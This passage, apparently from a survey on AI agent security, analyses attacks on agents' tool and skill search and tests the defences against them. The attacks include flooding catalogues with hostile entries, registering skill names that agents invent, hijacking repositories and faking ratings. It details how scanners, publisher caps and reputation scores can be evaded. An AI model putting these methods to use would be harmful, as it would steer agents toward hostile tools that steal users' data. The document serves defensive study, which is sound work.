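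False alarms can also inflate the measured rate of malicious skills. Guo and colleagues ran skill scanners on 4,000 of the most downloaded ClawHub skills, all of which had passed the registry's security screening. They treated these skills as harmless and recorded how many each scanner flagged. They also measured each scanner's recall, the share of malicious skills it caught, on their full benchmark of 3,944 skills, most of which they generated themselves.

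If a share *p* of a catalogue is malicious, and a scanner has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, it will flag

*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*

of all skills. The last column below applies this formula to an imaginary catalogue in which 2% of skills are malicious.

| Scanner | Harmless skills flagged | Malicious skills flagged | All skills flagged if 2% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0.1% | 21.6% | 0.5% |
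| Snyk Agent Scan | 2.1% | 28.7% | 2.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 15.5% | 86.6% | 16.9% |
| Sentry, full mode | 23.4% | 98.4% | 24.9% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 36.6% | 92.7% | 37.7% |
| SkillScan-Security | 63.6% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

The same catalogue could therefore appear anywhere from 0.5% to 64% malicious. Even the scanner with the highest recall here would raise more than ten false alarms for each malicious skill it found. The surveys used their own methods, so this doesn't prove that false alarms produced any particular published rate. Snyk's scanner, for instance, flagged only about 2% of harmless skills in this test, so its false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the 13.4%.

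Malicious skills are hard to identify because legitimate ones also install programs, run commands and ask for access tokens. Holzbauer and colleagues, in *Malicious Or Not* (2026), address this by using information about the repository that a skill comes from. An instruction to run a script may look alarming in a SKILL.md file read on its own but ordinary when the script belongs to a well-known project. Repository context can also mislead, because an attacker can copy a real project or take over its repository.

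A survey's result also depends on its date. The 1,184 skills that Antiy counted would make up 1.9% of the 64,000 skills on ClawHub in May 2026, but 30% of a catalogue the size of Snyk's sample. A registry's share of malicious skills can fall sharply because the registry removes one campaign or because honest developers publish more skills, even if attackers try just as hard.

Snyk's 1.9% is the most useful of these figures for judging malice, because it counts confirmed payloads and has a known denominator. It is still weak evidence of how often agents load malicious skills. A hundred malicious skills that nobody finds do less harm than one that ranks first for a common request, and none of these percentages reflects how skills rank or how often they are used.

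### Good entries that change hands

An entry that people had good reason to trust can also become malicious later. Many catalogues link to code in a developer's GitHub repository. If the developer deletes or renames the account, someone else may be able to claim the old address and put different code there. The catalogue entry keeps its name, ranking and users.

Yang and colleagues report that Holzbauer and colleagues crawled 238,180 skills and found 121, about 0.05%, that pointed to abandoned repositories anyone could claim. The figure does not show how many were actually taken over. But an attacker who wants access to existing users needs only one popular skill from the list, and a review of new submissions would not catch a change to a skill already in the catalogue.

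Attackers have used a more direct route in npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, which also distributes many MCP servers. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole developers' access tokens and used them to publish hostile versions of the developers' packages. Checking the publisher's name would not have exposed these versions, because they were published under the real maintainers' names. Each new victim gave the worm access to more packages, so one stolen account could lead to many hostile releases.

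In the TanStack attack of May 2026, the malicious versions carried valid provenance, a record of which project built a package and how. Provenance can expose a release that someone uploaded from their own computer with a stolen token, but not one built by the project's own compromised system.

These npm attacks matter for tool search because they do not change the ranking. The retriever returns the same entry, the agent selects the tool it has always used, and the description is still accurate. An operator who watches only for new publishers or sudden changes in rank would see nothing unusual.

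### Names that agents invent

If a user asks an agent to recommend a skill without giving it a catalogue to search, the agent can recommend one that doesn't exist. An attacker who expects this can publish a hostile skill under that name, and doesn't have to outrank a legitimate skill because none has the name.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, tested 12 combinations of models and agent software with 15,000 prompts. They took 5,000 prompts from questions on developer forums and built the other 10,000 from the descriptions of popular real skills. Most systems could search the web, but they had no dedicated skill index to consult. The researchers counted a name as invented only if they couldn't find it in their index of registries and skill collections or in a SKILL.md file on GitHub. These are six of the twelve results:

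| System | Distinct names recommended | Invented names | Share invented | Prompts with no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 6,039 | 2,982 | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 234 | 81 | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 5,602 | 363 | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in OpenClaw | 4,677 | 1,193 | 25.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 3,770 | 1,100 | 29.2% | 76.2% |
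| Ministral 3 8B in OpenCode | 4,830 | 2,994 | 62.0% | 81.8% |

The percentages are shares of distinct names, not of requests. Claude Code's share was 34.6%, but it usually recommended nothing. If it gave each of its 81 invented names once, it gave one for about 0.5% of prompts. By the same calculation, Sonnet alone gave one for about 20%.

Web search helped less than one might expect because the invented names describe real things. A search for file-system-operations returns many relevant pages, but none shows that a skill with that name exists. Other invented names were close to real ones. For example, Sonnet recommended evernote-debug-bund when the real skill was evernote-debug-bundle.

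The paper's totals don't agree. The 12 systems' counts of invented names add up to 18,338, but Yuan and colleagues report 5,669 distinct invented names, only 410 of which came from more than one system. Even if all 12 systems had produced every one of those 410, the counts would add up to at most 10,179. The 5,669 may include only names that passed an additional check, in which case the rates in the table are too high. The finding that every system invents names is much more reliable than any of the percentages.

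Whether a system repeats the same invented name matters to an attacker. Yuan and colleagues gave seven systems the same 500 prompts ten times each. For prompts where Sonnet invented a name, its most common invention appeared in an average of 7.8 of the ten runs. For the open models, the average was only 1.5 to 2 runs. Several models also invented some of the same names, and six models independently produced classification-model-builder.

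The researchers calculate that registering the 50 names Sonnet invents most often would cover 96% of its invented recommendations. But they chose the names and measured coverage on the same 500 prompts, so the figure shows how often Sonnet repeats itself on those prompts. An attacker who registered these names would cover a smaller share on new requests, perhaps much smaller.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether an agent would install such a skill. They published a harmless skill called classification-model-builder on GitHub and gave Claude Code the prompt that had produced the name. Claude Code made the same recommendation and, when told to install the skill, found their repository and did so. The attack can therefore work in practice, but the test ran in an isolated environment, and the study provides no evidence that attackers have registered invented names or that users have installed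 skills published under them.

### Ratings from connected accounts

An attacker can also promote an entry with fake ratings or downloads, but outsiders usually can't tell who downloaded it. Blockchain registries are an exception, because anyone can see which account gave each rating and where that account got its money.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, used such records to study ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until May 13. Because a new account needs currency to pay transaction fees, they traced the first payment each reviewer received to its source. They flagged reviewers who shared a source as a possible Sybil group.

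| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Ethereum looks the least affected, but most of its rated agents don't offer a service. Among the 253 that had a valid registration and declared a service, flagged ratings affected 205, or 81%. Removing the flagged ratings left 61 of these with no valid rating. For the other 144, the flagged ratings typically raised the score by 15.9 points.

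Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers on Ethereum choose the agents that customers are most likely to use. An agent with many ratings is also more likely to have at least one flagged rating by chance. Chance can't be the whole explanation, though, because 61% of all ratings for these agents were flagged, compared with 10% for agents whose registration had no link to a description.

A shared source of funds doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. For example, many unrelated people buy their first currency from the same exchange. The researchers excluded smart contracts as sources, but an exchange can also pay out from an ordinary account. The percentages of flagged reviewers could therefore be too high.

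Some of the rating behaviour is hard to explain as coincidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no further transactions. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the ratings on that blockchain. Flagged ratings there typically lowered an agent's score, so some of this activity may be careless automation rather than an attempt to promote anything.

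The design also makes scores easy to change. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

moves the average to any target τ. An agent with nine ratings that average 80 needs one rating of 180 to reach 90. The registry allows this because it accepts almost any number. Even the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings that average 99.9, would drop to zero after one rating of about −155,000. A limit of 100 would stop such extreme values, but nine ratings of 100 would still raise the first agent's average to 90.

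The standard doesn't recommend relying on this simple average. It tells users to choose which reviewers to trust and leaves it to other services to judge the reviewers. According to Xiong and colleagues, those services don't exist yet. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings also came with no evidence that the reviewer had used the agent.

The ERC-8004 results are evidence about reputation, not tool search, and the researchers didn't measure whether false ratings led anyone to choose a worse agent. In a skill registry, the closest equivalent to a rating is a download count. The ClawHub formula that Saha and colleagues modelled rewards downloads, but a download, like a rating, is weak evidence that anyone has used a skill successfully. The ERC-8004 results make fake downloads a realistic concern but can't show how common they are.

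### Tools that go missing without an attacker

To recognise an attack on availability, an operator has to know how often good tools are missing when there is no attack. Yang and colleagues measured this with 89 tasks for which a benchmark lists the right skills. The table shows the share of those skills that appeared in the top five results.

| Search method | 192 skills | 34,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
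| BM25 keywords | 54.6% | 39.1% |
| Embeddings | 54.6% | 37.9% |
| Embeddings and reranking | 58.1% | 43.3% |
| Embeddings and reranking, with added tags | Not tested | 47.8% |

In the larger catalogue, even the best of these methods missed more than half of the right skills. Some of the worst failures happened when the reranker chose the wrong skill from two with nearly the same description. Duplicates can therefore hide a useful skill, whether or not anyone intended them to.

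A missed skill doesn't always cause a failure, since another skill in the catalogue may work just as well. With one commercial reranker, the agent's pass rate was slightly lower on tasks where the search had found a listed skill than on those where it had not, so a low retrieval score is an imperfect measure of lost availability. Yang and colleagues cite stronger evidence from another study, in which Claude Opus 4.6 passed 51.2% of checks when researchers supplied suitable skills and 40.1% when it had to find them among 34,000.

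Agents do even worse when they have to name a skill without searching a catalogue. Yuan and colleagues asked four open models for skills known to exist, and the models gave the correct name for only 1.7% to 20.7% of the prompts.

A catalogue can also contain many entries that don't point to a usable service. In the ERC-8004 registries, 53% of agents on Ethereum, 37% on Base and 9% on BNB Smart Chain had no link to a description. Only 3%, 15% and 4%, respectively, had a valid description that declared a service. These figures may overstate the share of working agents, because the classification required only that the file list a service, not that the service respond to requests. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a description, so a rating doesn't show that there is anything to use.

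Many of these entries are probably placeholders that nobody finished. Others belong to platforms that register identities in bulk and pass them on to customers, though the reason makes little difference to an agent looking for a service.

### Whether flooding has already happened

These field studies don't show whether hostile entries have ever filled an agent's whole candidate set. Guo and colleagues studied the files and publishers of malicious skills, not the search results in which those skills appeared. Their sample does show that attackers publish enough entries to do so. One account published about 190 of the 247 cryptocurrency-related skills, more than the 145 entries that Jawad and Brunel needed on average to dominate searches for one task. If those 190 skills had similar descriptions, they could have filled the results for some wallet requests, whether or not the attacker intended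 it.

The ERC-8004 registries contain an even clearer example of crowding. Of the 98,702 agents with a usable description, 49,187 have essentially the same one, which presents them as trading agents that work across several blockchains. If one of these agents were the best match in an embedding search, near-copies would probably fill the rest of the results. A limit on results per publisher might not prevent this, because nearly all of these agents are on BNB Smart Chain, where ownership is spread across many accounts.

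There is no evidence that this was an attack, and the registry doesn't run an embedding search itself. But a company that built one over these descriptions without removing duplicates would start with a catalogue flooded with them.

A deliberate flood of hostile entries could easily go unnoticed in ordinary logs. A log may show that a search returned five tools, the agent called one and the tool replied, which looks like success. It doesn't show which tools the search would have returned without the hostile entries. Normal searches already miss the right tool so often that one more miss is not strong evidence of an attack.

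The evidence may also be split between companies. The registry may have the search query but not the task's outcome, while the company that runs the agent may know the outcome but not who published the competing entries. If the registry later deletes a hostile account, it also removes the entries an investigator would need to reconstruct the ranking.

An operator could test for flooding by keeping dated copies of the catalogue and the index, then repeating old searches with and without a suspicious group of entries. If removing the group brought legitimate tools back into the top five, the operator would know that the group had kept them from reaching agents, but would still have to find out whether this was deliberate.

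## Tests of defences

An operator can find a flood by repeating old searches, but too late to protect the agents that have already used the results. To prevent a flood, a defence has to restore a particular property of the search, such as the presence of a legitimate tool or a rank that the tool has earned. Most of the defences that researchers have tested restore a different property, or only part of the required one.

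### Six defences against flooding

Jawad and Brunel tested six defences one at a time on ToolBench, with 100 hostile entries in the catalogue. The retriever returned five entries, and GPT-4o chose among them.

| Defence | Domination rate | Agent selected a hostile tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Injection filter (Llama Prompt Guard) | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Keyword and embedding scores combined | 85.6% | 84.2% |
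| Removal of near-duplicates | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Diversity reranking | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Reputation in the ranking | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| At most two results per publisher | 0.0% | 41.4% |

The injection filter, a small model that scans text for hidden instructions, had no effect because ToolFlood's descriptions contain none. Adding BM25 scores to the embedding scores made little difference, probably because a description written to match a request also shares words with it. The duplicate filter drops an entry whose cosine similarity to a higher-ranked one exceeds 0.92. This brought a legitimate tool back onto the list for about one request in seven, but the agent hardly ever chose it. Few of the hostile entries are near-copies because the attack tends to select entries that cover different requests.

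Diversity reranking uses a method from 1998 called maximal marginal relevance. It takes the 50 best matches and fills the slots one at a time, each time choosing the entry *t* with the highest value of

0.5 × sim(*q*, *t*) − 0.5 × max sim(*t*, *s*),

where *q* is the request and *s* ranges over the entries already chosen. Suppose a hostile entry has the first slot. A second hostile entry with (invented) similarities of 0.72 to the request and 0.80 to the first entry scores −0.04. A legitimate tool with similarities of 0.60 and 0.55 scores 0.025 and takes the second slot.

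The similarity penalty can't affect the first slot, because the list is still empty. In a flooded catalogue the best match is usually hostile, so a hostile entry usually stays at the top. This helps explain why domination fell by more than half while hostile selection fell by only ten points. Jawad and Brunel print three examples from a run with 145 hostile entries. In one, reranking cut the number of hostile entries on the list from four to one, but the remaining one was in first place. In another, four of the five entries were still hostile after reranking. For the disposable-email request, reranking removed the one hostile entry. It also removed two legitimate tools that resembled the top result, disposable_email_validation and disposable_email_detection, because the method penalises similarity whether or not an attacker caused it.

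The reputation defence scores each entry as 0.7 times its similarity to the request plus 0.3 times its publisher's reputation. Jawad and Brunel simply assigned a reputation of 1 to legitimate tools and 0.3 to hostile ones. This gives legitimate tools a 0.21-point advantage, so a hostile entry's similarity must be more than 0.30 higher than a legitimate tool's to outrank it.

If the formula used raw cosine similarities, few hostile entries should be able to do this. The nearest legitimate tool was an average distance of 0.47 from the request across the ten tasks, so the fifth hostile entry would typically have to be within 0.17 of it. Yet hostile entries filled the list for 56.2% of requests. The researchers may have rescaled the similarities first, or applied the formula to a shortlist that contained only hostile entries. The second possibility would matter to any operator, because a reranker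 can't promote a tool that the first search didn't fetch.

Reputation left more lists fully hostile than diversity reranking did, but it protected the agent's choice better. Among lists that still contained a legitimate tool, the agent chose a hostile one from at least 58% with diversity reranking and 29% with reputation. Reputation did better because it moves hostile entries down the list wherever they appear, including from first place. An operator who compared these defences by domination rate alone would pick diversity reranking, the worse of the two.

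The cap on results per publisher did best on both measures. All the hostile entries came from one account, so at least three of the five slots went to other publishers. The agent still chose a hostile tool for 41.4% of requests, close to the 40% expected from choosing at random when two of the five entries are hostile. The cap put legitimate tools back on the list, but the agent showed little ability to tell them from the hostile ones. Some of the legitimate tools may also have been wrong for the task.

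This cap fails against an attacker with three accounts. An attacker needs *k*/*c* accounts, rounded up, to fill *k* slots under a cap of *c*, so a cap of one would raise the number to five. Jawad and Brunel acknowledge that a few accounts would get around the cap, although they didn't test this. They conclude that caps work only when publisher identities are hard to fake. Even when there is no attack, a cap of two hides one of the three best tools for a task if the same company publishes all three.

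None of these tests let the attacker adapt to the defence, and none combined two defences. Using a cap and reputation together might well work better than either alone, since the cap limits how many hostile entries appear and reputation affects their order.

### What an identity costs

Suppose verification costs each publisher $100 in fees and time (an invented figure). With a cap of two slots per publisher, an attacker needs three accounts, costing $300, to fill a five-slot list, while an honest hobbyist pays $100 to publish one free tool. Raising the price deters both, and the hobbyist will probably give up first. Verification does more good if it ties each account to a legal person. The operator can then apply the cap across all of a person's accounts and refuse to readmit anyone it has banned.

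A cap also limits what an attacker can do with a hijacked publisher account. Jawad and Brunel point out that the attacker would need to take over several accounts, or find one exempt from the cap, to fill the list.

Reputation creates a similar problem for newcomers. In the formula above, an honest new publisher with a starting reputation of 0.3 would need the same 0.30 advantage in similarity as the attacker. A better tool might then never reach the list, so a defence that keeps established tools present would hide new ones. The attacker also has a reason to build up a reputation, because at 0.8 the required advantage shrinks to less than 0.09.

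### Ratings from payments

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tried to make reputation expensive to fake by calculating it from buyers' past payments. They did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital currency used for most of these payments.

Anduin rates a new provider for a particular buyer by finding other buyers who have paid both the new provider and a provider that this buyer already uses. Each payment record becomes a link whose capacity is the amount paid. The basic score is the maximum flow, the largest amount that could pass from the buyer to the new provider without exceeding any link's capacity.

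For example, suppose an agent has paid provider A $4. A second buyer has paid $8 each to A and a new provider, B, and a third has paid $1 to each. B's basic score is 4, because the agent's $4 link to A caps it. This rule produces many ties, so Ramji and colleagues prefer a version that multiplies that link's value by the number of other buyers who have paid both providers. With two such buyers, B's score rises to 8.

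An attacker can create any number of fake buyers and have them pay a hostile provider, since the money stays in the attacker's hands apart from small transaction fees. But each fake buyer also has to pay a provider that the agent already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Every path to the hostile provider runs through those payments, so its score can't exceed their total, *m*, however many fake buyers there are.

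The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the agent has already paid, and that no honest buyer has paid the hostile provider. A provider that serves customers well for a month and then turns hostile breaks both assumptions for those customers. The cost estimate also counts payments to honest providers as a complete loss, although the attacker may be able to use the services it buys.

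Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on records of 66 million payments made over 157 days on x402, a payment system for agents. The median payment was one cent. They simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers who had spent a combined $41,331 over 90 days. Accuracy here means how often the new provider that a buyer paid next was the one rated highest.

| Rating | Accuracy | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top five |
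|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
| Number of buyers who share a provider with the agent | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

The amplified version is about as accurate as counting buyers who share a provider, and first place costs 23 times as much, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. But an agent that sees five providers can choose any of them, and a place in the top five costs only 4% of that spending, or about $2 per buyer. Capturing first place for the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, costs $291.

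Filling all five places may cost little more than taking the first. Anduin calculates each provider's score separately, so the same payments to a trusted provider can support five hostile providers at once. The fake buyers also have to pay the other four hostile providers, but that costs only transaction fees. Ramji and colleagues tested only a single hostile provider in their simulation, but this result follows from how they define the score. If this holds, Anduin makes domination cost about $10 per buyer. That is a substantial obstacle in a market of one-cent services, but it would do little to deter someone who wants to steal passwords.

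Anduin gives new buyers no ratings, and it can't rate a new provider until someone connected to the agent pays it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list. Free tools generate no payments, so Anduin can't rate most open skill catalogues. Its accuracy figures measure what buyers chose next, which may differ from what served them well.

### Scanning before admission

A registry can scan what publishers submit instead of judging the publishers themselves. Najjar and colleagues ran two skill scanners, from Cisco and NVIDIA, on 24 hostile packages built with their CORSA attack and on 2,000 harmless ones. Each scanner has a static mode, which checks for known patterns and traces what the code does without running it, and a second mode that also uses a language model.

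| Scanner | Hostile packages caught, out of 24 | False alarms, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, static | 0 | 47 |
| Cisco with GPT-5.4 | 2 | 63 |
| Cisco with Qwen3.8-27B | 18 | 48 |
| NVIDIA, static | 0 | 56 |
| NVIDIA with GPT-5.4 | 12 | 162 |
| NVIDIA with Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 84 |

The static scanners caught none of the 24 attacks and together raised about a hundred false alarms. The best combination missed five attacks. Surprisingly, both model-based scanners did much better with Qwen, a model small enough to run on a company's own machines, than with GPT-5.4. The difference may be due more to how well each model fits the scanners' prompts than to its ability to recognise an attack.

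All 24 packages contained the same harmful script, so a scanner that detected it in one package was likely to detect it in the others. Other scripts could give quite different results. The attacker also made no attempt to avoid detection. Saha and colleagues, among others, have found that hostile skills can get past a registry's review.

Even the best result would leave reviewers at a large registry with a lot of work. If 2% of the skills in a catalogue of 64,000 were malicious, the NVIDIA scanner with Qwen would catch about 1,010 of them and miss about 270. It would also flag about 2,630 harmless skills, so reviewers would have to read about 3,600 skills to find the 1,010 malicious ones.

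*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what review before admission can achieve. Its example is a skill whose code always sends an email and whose written instructions tell the agent what to put in it. Two versions of the skill have identical code, but one tells the agent to use a fixed template and the other tells it to copy a password from its context. If the reviewer's evidence leads to the same verdict on both versions, and the second would leak the password in some situation, then a reviewer who must never let a leak through has to keep both under supervision while they run.

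The proof is short because two versions that get the same verdict from reviewers must also get the same decision. How much the result matters in practice depends on how often reviewers can't tell such versions apart. A scanner that reads the instructions would catch a crude request for a password but might miss a plausible one, as did the detectors that Jia and colleagues tested.

Scanning helps establish that someone has reviewed the metadata and code, but it doesn't return a missing tool to the list or restore the rank it earned. A malware scanner will find nothing wrong with a large number of harmless, accurately described tools, yet they can still push the right tool off the list.

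### Proof that nothing has changed

A review is useful only if the agent later loads the same version the reviewer read. Registries can check this by comparing the file's cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, with that of the approved version. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved that fingerprint. An append-only record keeps a history that nobody can rewrite without leaving evidence.

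*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a system called SIGIL. A developer submits a skill, at least five auditors review it, and an append-only registry records the approved version. Each version's identifier is a hash of its content, developer, previous version and time of submission. When the agent requests a skill, a loader compares the skill with the registry's record before any of its text enters the context.

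Shen and colleagues tested the loader by making five kinds of change to each of 50 clean skills. The loader blocked all 250 altered copies. This confirms that the software works, but the result was expected because any change to a file changes its hash. Loading a skill took an average of 52 to 158 milliseconds, depending on where the registry stored its records, and nearly all of that time was spent fetching the record.

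In the other half of the experiment, the researchers submitted the same altered skills as new versions. The auditors rejected 95.1% of them and approved about 12. The loader would then have accepted those 12 as genuine every time, because the hash check only confirms that a skill matches the version the auditors approved.

Shen and colleagues report that a vote among six review methods correctly classified 97.6% of 1,079 skills. It missed 1.5% of the malicious skills and rejected 4.5% of the harmless ones. The vote weighted each method equally, but auditors on a working SIGIL committee would choose their own methods and have different voting weights. The researchers acknowledge that they used scanner output to help label the skills, which may inflate the measured accuracy of methods that rely on scanners.

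SIGIL works well for ensuring that a skill's metadata matches what auditors reviewed, at least when the agent loads skills as files. It has no effect on rank, because the model chooses a skill before the loader checks it. If auditors approved 100 harmless-looking entries for one task, every hash would match and the entries would still flood the results. A valid signature shows who approved a file, but not why it was published or whether it should rank first. The malicious TanStack releases, for example, had valid provenance.

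The append-only record would also keep the entries of a deleted account, so an investigator could repeat old searches if the registry had kept the ranking data too. The old version stays available while an update waits for review, which prevents an interruption in service but delays urgent security fixes.

### Voting over isolated passages

Some defences try to limit the influence of hostile text once it reaches the model. The best-known early example is RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. An ordinary system gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so one hostile passage can affect how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, so that a hostile passage can change only the answer based on it, and then combines the answers.

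Suppose the retriever returns five passages, and four of the five separate answers say that an address is disposable. An attacker who replaces one of the four leaves three correct answers against two, so the correct answer still wins. An attacker who replaces two can reverse the result. In general, if the correct answer has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the vote is safe against *m* replaced passages whenever

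*n*₁ − *n*₂ > 2*m*.

This guarantee is a certificate because it holds whatever the hostile passages contain. Longer answers rarely match word for word, so RobustRAG applies the same principle by counting keywords that recur across the answers or by combining the model's predictions for each next word.

With five unanimous passages, the formula allows at most two replacements. Under full domination the attacker has replaced all five, so the formula is still correct but its condition no longer holds. In Jawad and Brunel's test without a defence, this would have been the case for 89.4% of requests, not counting lists with three or four hostile entries, which also exceed the limit.

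Later work improves the vote without removing this limit. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for a large set of documents that don't contradict one another and favours those the search engine ranked higher. Favouring higher ranks makes sense on the web, where a good search engine has its own evidence about which pages are reliable. In a flooded tool catalogue, the hostile entries hold the highest ranks, so it would help the attacker.

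A publisher cap could make voting useful for tools. With a cap of two, an attacker with one account can supply at most two of five tools. If the other three work correctly, an agent could call all five and accept the majority answer. With a second account, the attacker could supply four. Checking an email address this way would take five calls instead of one, and it would send the address to every host, including the hostile ones. Voting also can't work for actions such as payments, because the agent would make the payment five times.

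### Checking each call before it runs

Run-time enforcement checks a call before the agent makes it. Li and colleagues' system, PACE, traces where the data in the call came from and looks for paths by which untrusted or secret data could reach an unsafe action. It also compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorises. PACE can then allow, block or change the call.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded without a defence and with PACE, for the worst group of attacks on each benchmark. AgentDojo and InjecAgent place hostile text in tool outputs, while MCPTox places it in tool descriptions.

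| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 48.0% → 0% | 99.8% → 5.1% | 100% → 8.1% |
| MCPTox | 32.5% → 0% | 56.5% → 2.6% | 86.9% → 2.7% |
| InjecAgent | 79.1% → 0% | 52.3% → 3.1% | 50.5% → 30.8% |

These reductions are large, except for InjecAgent with GPT-5.6-Luna. Across the full benchmarks, agents' task completion rates fell by at most three percentage points. On a smaller set of tasks from one benchmark, however, completion with Qwen fell from 66.7% to 33.3%, so the loss may depend heavily on the task. Li and colleagues also let an attacker search for ways around PACE on 30 targets. The attacker succeeded on none of them, compared with 21 when there was no defence. With only 30 targets, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

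The formal guarantees don't fully apply to these results. Li and colleagues proved them for a strict version of PACE but tested a more permissive one, which can restore a blocked call when the second check approves it. Restoring calls matters because the first check alone blocks too many of them, cutting task completion on one set of tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%.

PACE would probably allow the call to the fake email checker that always answers "not disposable", because the call is authorised and sends only the expected data. If the tool also asked for the whole conversation, PACE would have a reason to intervene. PACE can therefore limit what a hostile tool does once it is on the list, but it cannot add a tool that the search left out. After PACE blocks a hostile call, the agent may try the next hostile tool.

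ClawGuard, which Zhao and colleagues built to defend OpenClaw, has the same limit, because neither version checks nor run-time checks alter the search results. Shen and colleagues classify it as a defence that acts only when an agent uses a skill, and do not credit it with protecting the stored version. That seems a little harsh, since ClawGuard ties each approval to one version of a skill's content.

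### Pinned tools, reserved slots and alarms

The simplest way to guarantee that a tool is present is to pin it, which means loading its definition for every request so that the agent doesn't have to search for it. Anthropic's tool search allows this because the developer chooses which tools to hold back for search. Hostile entries can't hide a pinned tool, however many there are, although the agent may still choose a persuasive rival. Pinning works for tasks that the developer can foresee and for safeguards such as a fraud check, but it can't cover a catalogue of thousands of tools.

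An operator could reserve some slots for tools from a vetted list. Reserving three of five would limit an attacker outside that list to two slots, even with a hundred accounts, which a publisher cap can't do. The closest evidence is the cap experiment, where the agent still chose a hostile tool for 41.4% of requests when it was shown at most two. Reserving four slots would leave an attacker only one, and the rate would fall to about 20% if the agent again chose no better than at random. But every honest publisher outside the vetted list would have to compete for that same slot. Reserved slots help only if the vetted list contains a suitable tool and the search finds it.

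Jawad and Brunel did not measure how often the right tool appears or how often the agent chooses it, although both measures would be easy to add. An experiment could keep the same 100 hostile entries, vary the number of reserved slots, and record both counts. The second count matters because a reserved slot filled by an irrelevant tool would bring the domination rate to zero without helping the user.

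Alarms would address visible failure, which most of these defences do not. A sudden change in the results for a common request, especially if the new entries are all recent, might be a better signal than a list filled by one publisher. An operator could then show the agent the previous results until someone had checked the change. A good new tool would sometimes set off the same alarm, and a patient attacker could add entries slowly enough to avoid it. Before relying on such an alarm, an operator would need to know how much the results for ordinary requests change from week to week in a catalogue that nobody is attacking.
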